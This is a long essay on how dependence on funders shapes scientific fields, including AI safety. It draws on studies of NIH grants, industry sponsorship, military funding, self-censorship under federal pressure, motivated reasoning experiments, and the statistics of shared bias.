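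Their own model supports having an agency fund scientists chosen by lottery. When the lottery was the only source of funding, all the scientists came to believe the truth in every run they plotted. The lottery also delayed the damage when the company was funding research alongside it. But they assumed that the average scientist's method confirms the true hypothesis 55% of the time. A lottery reproduces whatever the average scientist would find, so it would not help a field whose usual methods were misleading.

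These simulations show that a field can be unsound even if each of its members is honest, which refutes a common defence of industry funding. None of them can show how often industrial selection happens.

### What it costs to change a topic

Both models assume that scientists keep their methods when they receive funding. Established biomedical researchers do seem hard to redirect with funding. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, examined competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Unrelated limits on the NIH's budget gave some applicants with equally good proposals different chances of winning, so Myers could compare them to separate the effect of the grant from differences between the scientists. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic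 the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Few scientists strayed far from their earlier work to enter. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that similarity to their past research affected whether they entered much more than the size of the prize did. Being among the closest 1% of matches had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing their research by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. This estimate is less certain than the comparison of winners and losers because it depends on a model of how scientists weigh money against the trouble of changing direction.

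If *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) is right, a funder who wants more work on a topic will usually find it cheaper to support people who already do it than to persuade others to switch. That can be good for the research, too. The paper found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost of those grants. But this difference in cost also means that funders mostly change a field by changing who is in it, and they can do this while leaving every grantee free to follow their own interests.

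The estimate may not apply to AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may have to replace equipment, staff and years of specialised training, while a young AI safety researcher may need only a new mentor and some computing time. When switching is this easy, funding can redirect people as well as select them. The junior researchers described in the previous section, who took up AI control because programmes and small grants were available, may be an example.

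### When a leading scientist dies

Senior scientists can also keep people out of a field, with or without money. To measure this, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared the narrow subfields in which each had recently published with similar subfields whose stars had lived. A scientist's death seldom has anything to do with the state of the research, so a change that appears only in the subfields that lost a star was probably caused by the death.

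After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase at 8.6% in an earlier draft. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that became highly cited. So the subfields had been missing good work that scientists elsewhere could have done.

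Money seems to explain less of this than one might expect. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars used their influence over grants or journals to block outsiders. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge them. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered where the star's surviving collaborators controlled grants or journals, or where the researchers were especially close-knit, though the evidence for these obstacles is only suggestive. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and AI safety, with its few large employers, is such a field. Still, their results suggest that spreading funding among more funders would not by itself open a field whose newcomers are afraid to contradict its most admired members.

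### Which questions industry pays for

Funding selects questions as well as people. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched three databases for research from any field on how industry influences the choice of topics, and found 36 studies published up to September 2017. According to the university's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), 19 of them showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Medical companies paid for studies of drugs and devices. Food companies preferred research on single nutrients to research on whole diets, because a manufacturer can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

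These 19 studies compared the topics of research funded by different sponsors at one point in time, so they cannot show whether the money changed anyone's topic or went to people who had already chosen it. As Fabbri's co-author Lisa Bero concedes, it is not surprising that companies study their own products. This becomes harmful if nobody else funds the remaining questions.

Seven other studies give better evidence of intention because they used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents describe plans to build research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect the companies in court, and to spread those agendas through conferences and committees. However, researchers usually get such documents through lawsuits or leaks, so these companies may be worse than most.

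The last ten studies asked researchers about their experience. Researchers who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Opinions about whether industry should help set research agendas were mixed, and mostly matched whether they took industry money. Either the money had changed people's opinions, or people with favourable opinions were more willing to take it.

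Coca-Cola's grants show how sponsors can steer attention without asking for a false result. In another study, Fabbri and colleagues looked for research projects funded by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects concerned physical inactivity and 10% the consumption of highly processed food. Lack of exercise does harm people, so all of these studies could be sound. But a reader who counted them would get the impression that exercise matters four times as much as processed food. The percentages need some caution because only Coca-Cola and a research centre owned by the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail for the analysis.

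*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies of universities' commercial ties disagree about whether industry skews academic research, and criticises both sides for relying on case studies and researchers' self-reports. Self-reports can miss industry's influence because researchers may not notice what affects their choices. Studies that look only at direct payments can miss it too, because academics with no sponsor may take up topics that industry has made fashionable, as the unfunded cardiologists did with the quick measure of drug success.

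### Military money in physics and oceanography

Historians can sometimes see why a funder chose one project over another, because the letters and committee papers survive. Paul Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) describes American physics after the Second World War, when the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all the federal money for physics on university campuses. Forman argued that physicists were mistaken in believing they chose their own problems, and that the discipline had turned towards the techniques and devices its funders wanted.

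Forman's main example was quantum electronics, which uses the energy levels of atoms and molecules to generate or amplify radiation. The physicist Charles Townes thought of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. His laboratory at Columbia University also depended on military money. The Navy hoped for better radar and communications, but the same line of research led to laser eye surgery and fibre-optic networks.

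The historian Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that Forman was comparing real physics with a pure physics that had never existed. The military had also paid for research with little obvious military use, including particle accelerators. Kevles was right that nobody can say what American physicists would have studied with the same budget and a different funder. Without military money, their budget would probably have been much smaller, and some of the questions Forman thought they neglected would have gone unstudied anyway.

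In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes found that US Navy funding brought both gains and losses to oceanography. During the Cold War the Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it needed to understand how sound travels through the sea. That depends on temperature, salt and pressure, and the Navy paid for research on all of these. It also built the research submarine *Alvin* for its own purposes. In 1977 scientists used *Alvin* to explore hot springs on the Pacific floor and found animals that live without sunlight, one of the great biological discoveries of the century.

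The Navy also kept detailed measurements of the sea floor secret, which hindered scientists studying how continents move. At the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a group of senior scientists rebelled in the early 1960s against a director they thought was putting the Navy's needs ahead of basic science. They lost and some of them left, which shifted the institution's outlook even though neither side had persuaded the other.

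The gaps in the Navy's programme became obvious in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the Pacific by sending low-frequency sound across it. Members of the public asked whether the noise would harm whales, and hardly anyone had studied that question despite decades of generous funding for research on underwater sound.

### Undone science

Sociologists call such gaps undone science, meaning research that some people would find useful but that nobody with money chooses to fund. *Undone Science* (Frickel et al., 2010) illustrates the idea with a dispute over chlorine. In 1992 the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada on the Great Lakes, recommended that industry phase out chlorine and its compounds as raw materials. Environmental groups argued that industry made too many of these compounds to test each one, so governments should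 treat them as a class. The chemical industry wanted to judge each substance separately. Most research followed the industry's approach, which left few studies of the risks of chlorine chemistry as a whole or of possible replacements.

In this case a public body had asked for a policy, and deciding on it required research that hardly anyone was doing, so calling this a gap reflects more than personal preference. Other gaps are harder to interpret, since scientists ignore many questions that are dull or that nobody knows how to answer. A missing study is better evidence against a funder if competent people proposed it, could have done it, and explained who would use the result. Even then, a funder with a limited budget may have had something better to support.

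### Research funded by technology companies

The oceanographers needed the Navy's ships and secret measurements as well as its money. Researchers who study social media and AI are in a similar position because companies own the data they need. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue that this dependence has helped turn research away from platform design and towards users. Companies have at times given academics data about what users share, but little about how their systems choose what to show. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or assisted research on small prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories. If most studies of misinformation concern users, readers may come to see users as the main cause.

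A study of the 2020 US election shows how a company can select researchers through access. Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with two academic leaders who already had ties to it. The leaders could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and the design of every experiment needed Meta's approval. The project's appointed outside observer called this "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who don't accuse these academics of misconduct, worry that access to unusually large datasets helps researchers publish in the best journals, and that some of them will later edit those journals and decide what others may publish. In Holman and Bruner's model, productive researchers gain influence over newcomers in much the same way.

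Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found signs that researchers don't disclose their ties to industry. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people whom the company has funded or given fellowships, but a search of a large database found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its money. The two figures count different things, since a student on a fellowship may publish nothing and a professor may publish ten papers. They are a reason to suspect poor disclosure, but they can't show how common it is. The article's argument rests on cases that Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose, so it can show how influence might work and that some companies have behaved badly, but not how much of the research on technology would be different with other funders.

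Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, offer counts in place of cases. They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and used the acknowledgements to see who had funded each. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because authors forget to mention funding and companies often help with computing power or data. Other researchers cite the industry-funded papers much more than the rest:

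| Source of funding, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The medians are a better guide, because these percentages come from dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by its number of papers. The h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favors the smallest group, which here is the industry-funded papers.

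Their claim that industry-funded research is insular is weaker than it sounds. Industry-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than the average for all three groups, but papers in the other two groups favour citations within their own group even more strongly. The range of subjects cited differs only a little between groups. The ten most-cited fields receive 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or nonprofit funding, and 72% in the remaining papers.

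Companies may have caused little of the difference in citations. They can pick researchers who were already successful, and many of the papers they fund introduce tools that other researchers then have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, a widely used software library for machine learning. Across individual papers, the correlation between funding and citations is only 0.133. Gnewuch and colleagues take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that share is the square of the correlation, or just under 2%.

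Industrial selection also requires companies to choose researchers whose methods or topics suit them, and citation counts cannot show whether they do. A better test would follow Myers and compare researchers who narrowly won a company's funding with equally good applicants who narrowly missed it, but only the companies know who those applicants were.

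## How dependence changes what researchers say and believe

Selection can narrow a field even when every researcher in it is honest and speaks freely. Dependence on a payer can also change what the remaining researchers say or believe. Some censor themselves, keeping a doubt private because stating it might cost them money. Others come to sincerely believe the convenient conclusion through motivated reasoning. Both may say the same thing in public, but only those who censor themselves have a doubt they could admit later.

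### The price of speaking

Suppose a researcher thinks that her funder's favourite programme is failing, and that she has a 5% chance of losing a $150,000 grant if she says so publicly. Her expected loss is 0.05 × $150,000, or $7,500. If speaking is worth less to her than that, she will stay silent. More generally, a doubter speaks when *v* > *pL*, where *v* is the value of speaking to her, *p* the chance of punishment and *L* the loss if she is punished.

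Dependence raises the expected loss mainly by increasing *L*, the amount a researcher stands to lose. If another funder would probably cover $100,000 of the lost grant, the expected loss drops to $2,500. The risk also accumulates, so a researcher who voices ten public doubts, each with a 5% risk, has a 40% chance of losing the grant at some point. Researchers can only guess *p*, the probability of losing the grant, and junior researchers who were afraid to ask a mentor for time to read may have greatly overestimated their risk.

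In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, the economist Glenn Loury (2026) argues that *v* tends to be small for the speaker even when the doubt is valuable to everyone else. He writes that the benefits of candour are spread among many people, while the damage to a reputation is personal and hard to repair. He adds that the value of speaking depends on the chance of persuading anyone. In his account, scholars are used to being wrong and can bear a rebuttal, but they fear that the audience will decide they are the wrong kind of person.

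### Why dissent looks like disloyalty

Loury explained that fear decades earlier in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*. He argued that the people most faithful to a community's values are usually also those who most want to stay in good standing with it, and that the community withdraws that standing from people whose statements offend its values. So when somebody makes an offending statement, listeners who know nothing else about the speaker have reason to think he does not share those values.

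When a community punishes people for voicing a doubt, voicing it can become strong evidence that the speaker isn't committed to the community's goal. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people all say they want AI to be safe. Ninety mean it, and ten care more about something else. Twenty of the ninety, and all of the ten, doubt that the main funder's strategy will work. If all thirty doubters spoke, a listener who heard one of them would put the chance that the speaker was uncommitted at 10 in 30. Now suppose the community punishes the doubt, so that only two of the twenty committed doubters and eight of the ten others still voice it. The chance rises to 8 in 10, though nothing about the strategy has changed. The eighteen committed doubters who kept quiet can see this, which gives them another reason to stay quiet.

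No one in the example is foolish or malicious, and the listeners' inference is correct. Loury calls the result an equilibrium because each person's behaviour makes sense given everyone else's. When the people who judge loyalty also hand out the grants, a researcher who loses standing with them also loses income.

The inference should be weaker in a small field, where people know one another's records. But a good record does not always help. Loury recalls that during the American campaign for sanctions against South Africa in the 1980s, activists dismissed even lifelong opponents of apartheid, such as Helen Suzman, who thought sanctions would do more harm than good. The South African government made the same argument, and that was enough to make it suspect. AI safety researchers who think a particular danger is exaggerated are in a similar position, since companies that oppose regulation say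 the same. However, Loury chose his cases to illustrate a theory, so we can't tell from them how often loyal doubters stay silent.

### Preference falsification

Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied people who go further than silence and publicly support what they privately reject. He called this preference falsification. *Chameleon voters and public choice* (Kuran, 1987) sets out one implication, that a policy few people favour in private can win strong public support.

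Hidden opposition also explains how a regime can look secure and then collapse. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as spring 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that everyone misjudged the situation because most of the Shah's opponents hid their opposition from one another.

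Kuran's model gives each person a private preference *x* between 0, full support for the present order, and 1, full support for replacing it. The person then declares a public preference *y*. The declaration brings utility from two sources:

*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(1 − |*x* − *y*|)

*R* is the reputational reward, which grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. *N* is the satisfaction of integrity, which is greatest when the public statement matches the private view. Kuran simplifies the model by assuming that everyone declares either 0 or 1.

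To apply this to a research field, let 0 stand for endorsing the prevailing strategy and 1 for openly doubting it, and let *S* be the share of colleagues a researcher expects to doubt it openly. Suppose the reward for joining a side equals that side's share, and integrity is worth 0.8 times the match between statement and belief. A researcher with fairly strong doubts, at *x* = 0.8, gets *S* + 0.64 from voicing them and (1 − *S*) + 0.16 from hiding them, so voicing them is better only if *S* is above 0.26. In a field of a hundred, sixty such doubters would all stay silent if each expected twenty open dissenters, but all would speak if each expected thirty. A few resignations, or one well-known person's change of mind, might move the field from one state to the other.

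Kuran's model leaves out any benefit a person gets from improving the outcome, because one citizen can hardly affect who governs a country. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book, lists that benefit as a separate kind of utility. This benefit matters more in research than in a revolution, since one good argument can sometimes redirect a field of a few hundred people. We should therefore expect scientists to hide their views less than a dictator's subjects do, though we can't use the model to estimate how much less.

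### Reading silence

In a field of a hundred researchers, six open dissenters imply about sixty doubters if one doubter in ten speaks up, but only twelve if half do. Observers who assume the other ninety-four are satisfied would overlook about fifty-four doubters in the first case and six in the second. Observers who have doubts themselves may then keep quiet because they think they are nearly alone, which further lowers the share of doubters who speak.

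The six are also unlikely to be typical. Loury expects that the people who speak will be those a penalty can't hurt and those who reject the audience's values altogether, while cautious people with moderate doubts stay silent. A community that hears criticism mainly from its angriest members may wrongly conclude that its other members have none.

It would be just as wrong to assume that every silence hides a majority who disagree, because anyone can arrive at such a majority by assuming that few dissenters speak up. Many people say nothing because they agree, have no opinion or are busy, which also makes it hard to interpret the silence of researchers over a November 2026 statement criticising Anthropic. Finding the true rate at which dissenters speak requires either learning what people think when speaking has no consequences for them, or observing a change in those consequences sharp enough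 to reveal who was responding to them.

### Scientists on a list

The sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American departments about knowledge they had chosen not to pursue. *Forbidden Knowledge*, published in 2005, reported that informal pressures, such as fear of how activists or colleagues might react, often constrained the researchers more than laws and regulations did.

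A political attack on the NIH in 2003 let her study a group under a specific threat. That July the House of Representatives came within two votes of cancelling five NIH grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour. In October a congressional staff member sent the NIH a list, compiled by a conservative lobbying group, of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The NIH reviewed and defended all of the grants, and nobody lost funding.

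Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the 162 scientists whose grants had come under attack and surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Half (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their proposals. One, for example, now described sex workers as "women at risk". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority preferences, and another 17% had dropped studies or not renewed them. Four of the 82 changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, including one who left academic research.

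Most of the scientists thought that the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, yet only a third expected more trouble getting money themselves. According to Kempner, they felt safe because they had already edited their proposals as a precaution, sometimes on the advice of NIH staff. Nearly all had applied to the NIH again. They could not replace it as a payer, since no private funder could pay for projects of the size they wanted.

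About 10% felt only pride at being on the list, and some called it a badge of honour, but even they removed words from their proposals.

The figures rest on what scientists remembered two or three years later about their own motives. Kempner had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list, and she says the study cannot prove that the controversy caused the changes. The survey could err in either direction, because some scientists refused to take part for fear that Congress would subpoena the data, and others were eager to tell their story. She also points out that once scientists had removed the controversial words, nobody could search the NIH's database to find out whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen.

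### Rewording under federal pressure in 2025 and 2026

Two decades later, federal pressure affected far more researchers. Executive orders in January 2025 led US agencies to screen grants for content related to diversity and gender. In February, newspapers published lists of words the agencies were flagging, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". Agencies then canceled many grants, so researchers had more reason to be afraid than in 2003.

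Surveys suggest that about half of researchers edited their proposals. In a poll by SciOPS, Arizona State University's survey panel of academic scientists, 55% reported editing keywords. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, written by two of the researchers behind the poll, reports 280 replies from 131 universities. Almost half of the scientists had reframed a research topic out of concern for their work or career, 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic. The article describes the keyword question as covering people who had "reviewed or adjusted" their wording, so the 55% may include some who checked their proposals and changed nothing.

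State governments have had a similar effect. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* found that 20% of researchers had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies, rising to 29% in states that restrict teaching or programmes on diversity and "divisive concepts".

The grant texts show the editing directly. BMJ Group summarises an analysis of 17,701 new NIH grants, in which words associated with diversity became 25% less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025. Most of the drop came between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Applications usually take months to become grants, so few scientists could have written new proposals in response to the election that quickly. Part of the drop may instead reflect a different mix of grants. Comparing 1,967 grants with their earlier versions avoids that problem.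 In 2025, diversity-related words disappeared from these abstracts at ten times the rate of other words.

Much of this editing was not voluntary. In March 2025 the NIH told its officials to ask for "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) to be removed from grants that used it but did not support DEI activities. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed 5,461 continuing grants that contained words on a federal screening list. Within a year, 39.7% of their summaries no longer contained any of those words, compared with 0.08% the year before. The records do not show whether a scientist or an official made each change, so self-censorship cannot be separated from compliance.

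They also show how editing can mislead people who rely on the text. The NIH uses software to read grant summaries and report how much it spends on each subject. Among projects that the NIH kept funding in its category for racial and ethnic minority health, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. Published spending in the category fell from $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion in a year. Cancelled or expired grants explain most of the fall, but among the grants that Xie and colleagues could trace, about a fifth of it came from projects that kept their funding but no longer named a racial or ethnic group in their summaries.

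It is less clear whether the research also changed. Reviewers compared 70 projects' old summaries with new ones that no longer named a group, and found that 49 now described their aims differently, while 20 differed only in wording. Only 4.5% of clinical trials linked to such projects had stopped early by September 2026, compared with 2.5% of trials linked to projects whose summaries had not changed, and the difference could be due to chance.

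Self-censorship is easier to isolate in economics, because economists post working papers before any journal or agency reviews them. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They divided US papers by whether at least half of each paper's authors worked at universities that got an above-average share of their research money from the federal government. They then measured the share of papers whose abstracts used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. After January 2025, this share fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the less dependent ones. That drop is substantial, since about 11% of all the papers used flagged words in this way.

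Few of the economists had federal grants of their own. Only 17.7% of US papers acknowledged federal money, and excluding those papers gave a similar result. The response was larger at universities that got a larger share of their research budget from the federal government, but it did not grow with the dollar amount. This fits the idea that dependence matters more than the amount of money. It is less clear why economists would protect their universities' grants. They may have responded to anxious colleagues or administrators, though the estimate barely changed when Rohner and colleagues accounted for universities' own retreats from diversity policies.

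About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists changed topics as well as words. But there are too few papers to be sure, and the count would also miss a paper that kept its topic but dropped every flagged word.

All these researchers faced a government that had named the offending words and was cancelling grants. AI safety's funders have done nothing like this. The American figures show that researchers adjust quickly to an open threat from a funder they cannot easily replace, but are little evidence of how much people censor themselves over an ordinary grant renewal.

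### Believing what suits one's side

The best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a side, so they can't choose the one that already fits their views.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described experiments in which students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a case based on a real Texas lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same file and then tried to negotiate a settlement for real money. Delay cost both sides money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's earlier decision set the payment. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 higher than the defendants', and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

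A later version varied when the students learned their roles. When they knew their side before reading the file, the two sides' guesses differed by $18,555, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side after reading, the guesses differed by $6,936, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise while people take in the evidence, because a student who already knows he is the plaintiff notices and remembers what helps the plaintiff.

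Warning people about the bias did little good, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. But asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of negotiations that failed from 35% to 4%.

Scientists are not supposed to take sides, so an experiment on auditors comes closer to the position of a paid researcher. Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company chooses and pays them. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company for sale and asked them to value it. Some acted as buyer or seller, and others as an auditor advising one of them. After the auditors gave their public valuations, the experimenters asked for their private estimates and paid them for coming close to the estimates of impartial experts. *Why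 Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), an earlier article about this research by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, reported that in these private estimates the sellers' auditors still valued the company about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

If the auditors had only been telling clients what they wanted to hear, they would have corrected their figures once they were paid to be accurate. The 2002 article also described a test in which 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged whether some ambiguous accounts followed the rules. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

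These experiments used small payments and lasted minutes or hours. Real researchers have years to check their conclusions and colleagues who may catch their mistakes, but they also have careers at stake and years to grow attached to whoever pays them. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in real life than in the laboratory. The experiments also used deliberately ambiguous cases. A lab employee has little room to misread whether a model passed a test that has one right answer, but a lot of room when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

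### When having to explain oneself helps

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on one obvious remedy, making people justify their judgements to somebody else, and found that it can help or harm depending on the audience.

People who have to justify their opinions to an audience tend to move towards its view if they know it, which saves them the trouble of working out their own. If they don't know it, they are more likely to consider several sides and prepare for objections. Someone who has not yet formed an opinion may think more carefully on learning that they will have to justify it, while someone who has already taken a position mostly looks for ways to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn in advance that they will answer to an audience whose views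 they don't know, and which is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached a judgement than in what it was.

A progress report to a grantmaker with well-known opinions fails several of these conditions, because the researcher knows what the reader hopes to hear and has already spent a year on the approach. Review by an anonymous expert, agreed before the work begins, meets more of them. Lerner and Tetlock also warned that thinking harder does not always improve judgment. In some experiments, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details because they tried to take everything into account.

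### Funding and published conclusions

In medicine, published studies lean towards whoever paid for them, as we would expect if money affects what researchers say and believe. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

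| Outcome | Ratio, industry-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

Favourable conclusions were about a third more common in sponsored studies. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion, since the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the pattern. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

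The effect can be far larger when an industry is defending itself. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the evidence. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Tied authors therefore reached the industry's conclusion about seven times as often. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds ratio was 88.4, with a 95% interval from 16.4 to 476.5. This ratio compares odds, so it doesn't mean that tied authors were 88 times as likely to reach that conclusion. The interval is wide because so few tied authors disagreed with the industry.

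### Biased researchers or well-chosen ones

Neither set of figures shows that money changed anybody's mind. A drug company can get favourable results by testing only its most promising products, comparing them with a placebo or a weak dose of a rival drug, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. All of this could happen even if every scientist who ran a trial reasoned honestly.

The last row of the table measures judgement more directly, because it compares each study's conclusions with its own results. A company's choice of drug or comparison affects the results, but it does not explain why the conclusions would go beyond them. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched the results less often, which suggests that someone interpreted the results generously. That person may have been a scientist influenced by the money, an optimist the company had picked for that reason, or an employee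 of the sponsor who helped write the paper.

Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews on passive smoking rules out some other explanations, since all the reviewers could read the same published studies, but it cannot separate bias from selection. Thirty-nine of the reviews found no harm. If their authors had all been sceptics from the start, and the tobacco industry had found and supported 29 of them, along with two authors who disagreed, the figures would be exactly the same without any author having changed his mind. The odds ratio of 88 shows that industry support and the industry's conclusion were strongly associated, but even a much larger ratio would not show which came first.

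Random assignment can separate the effect of a role from the effect of selection. The bargaining and auditor experiments assigned roles at random and found that a role can bias sincere judgement even without selection. A field experiment on how Indian auditors are paid extends this evidence to real work. Together, these experiments make it unlikely that selection explains all of the funding effect in medicine, but they cannot show how much of it selection explains.

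Rohner and colleagues dealt with selection differently, by following individual economists over time, which removes any fixed difference between people at different universities. When they classified economists by their own university, flagged content was only 1.2 percentage points lower at the more dependent universities, which could easily be chance. When they classified papers by where most of the team worked, flagged content in the same economist's papers was 2.7 points lower on teams from dependent universities. However, economists choose their co-authors, so selection may explain some of this second difference. Both estimates also measure what people wrote about, and a researcher may drop a topic to stay out of trouble without changing his beliefs.

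## How individual bias becomes group error

A bias too slight to matter much in one researcher can do serious damage to a field when many researchers share it. Pooling a community's judgements tends to cancel out the mistakes its members make separately, but not the ones they have in common.

### Averaging removes only separate errors

Suppose *n* researchers each estimate the same number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a safety filter will miss, and an observer takes the average. The observer should expect this much squared error:

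mean squared error = *b*² + *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

The shared bias, *b*, is how far everyone's estimates lean in the same direction. The individual spread, *σ*, is the standard deviation of each person's error around that lean. The correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The part in brackets comes from adding *n* variances of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², then dividing by *n*². As more researchers join, only the term (1 − *ρ*)/*n* shrinks.

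The table sets *σ* at 10 and gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is a typical error in the original units.

| Researchers' errors | One researcher | Average of 100 | Average of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no shared bias | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Correlated (*ρ* = 0.2), no shared bias | 10.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Independent, shared bias (*b* = 5) | 11.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

A shared bias of 5 raises one researcher's typical error from 10 to 11.2, which someone checking that researcher's record would hardly notice. But it makes the error in the average of a hundred researchers' estimates about five times larger. A correlation of 0.2 between researchers' errors does almost as much harm, even if each researcher's typical error stays at 10. With that correlation, the average of a hundred researchers' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones,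 and adding another 9,900 researchers would barely improve it.

Economic dependence can produce both problems. If everyone who pays researchers would like to hear that a danger is under control, and the researchers lean that way on every question, they share a bias. If the researchers only learned from the same mentors and read the same experiments, their errors will be correlated but may go in either direction on a given question. If half the researchers lean 5 too high and half 5 too low, their biases cancel and the typical error of the average returns to 1.0.

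The amount of disagreement in a group doesn't reveal a shared bias. Researchers whose estimates all lean 5 too high disagree with one another as much as unbiased researchers do, so their average looks just as reliable. Correlated errors are even more misleading. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimates scatter slightly less than independent ones would, so their average looks more precise, even though its typical error is more than four times as large.

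### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a similar result about majority votes. If voters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a shared bias reduces each voter's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

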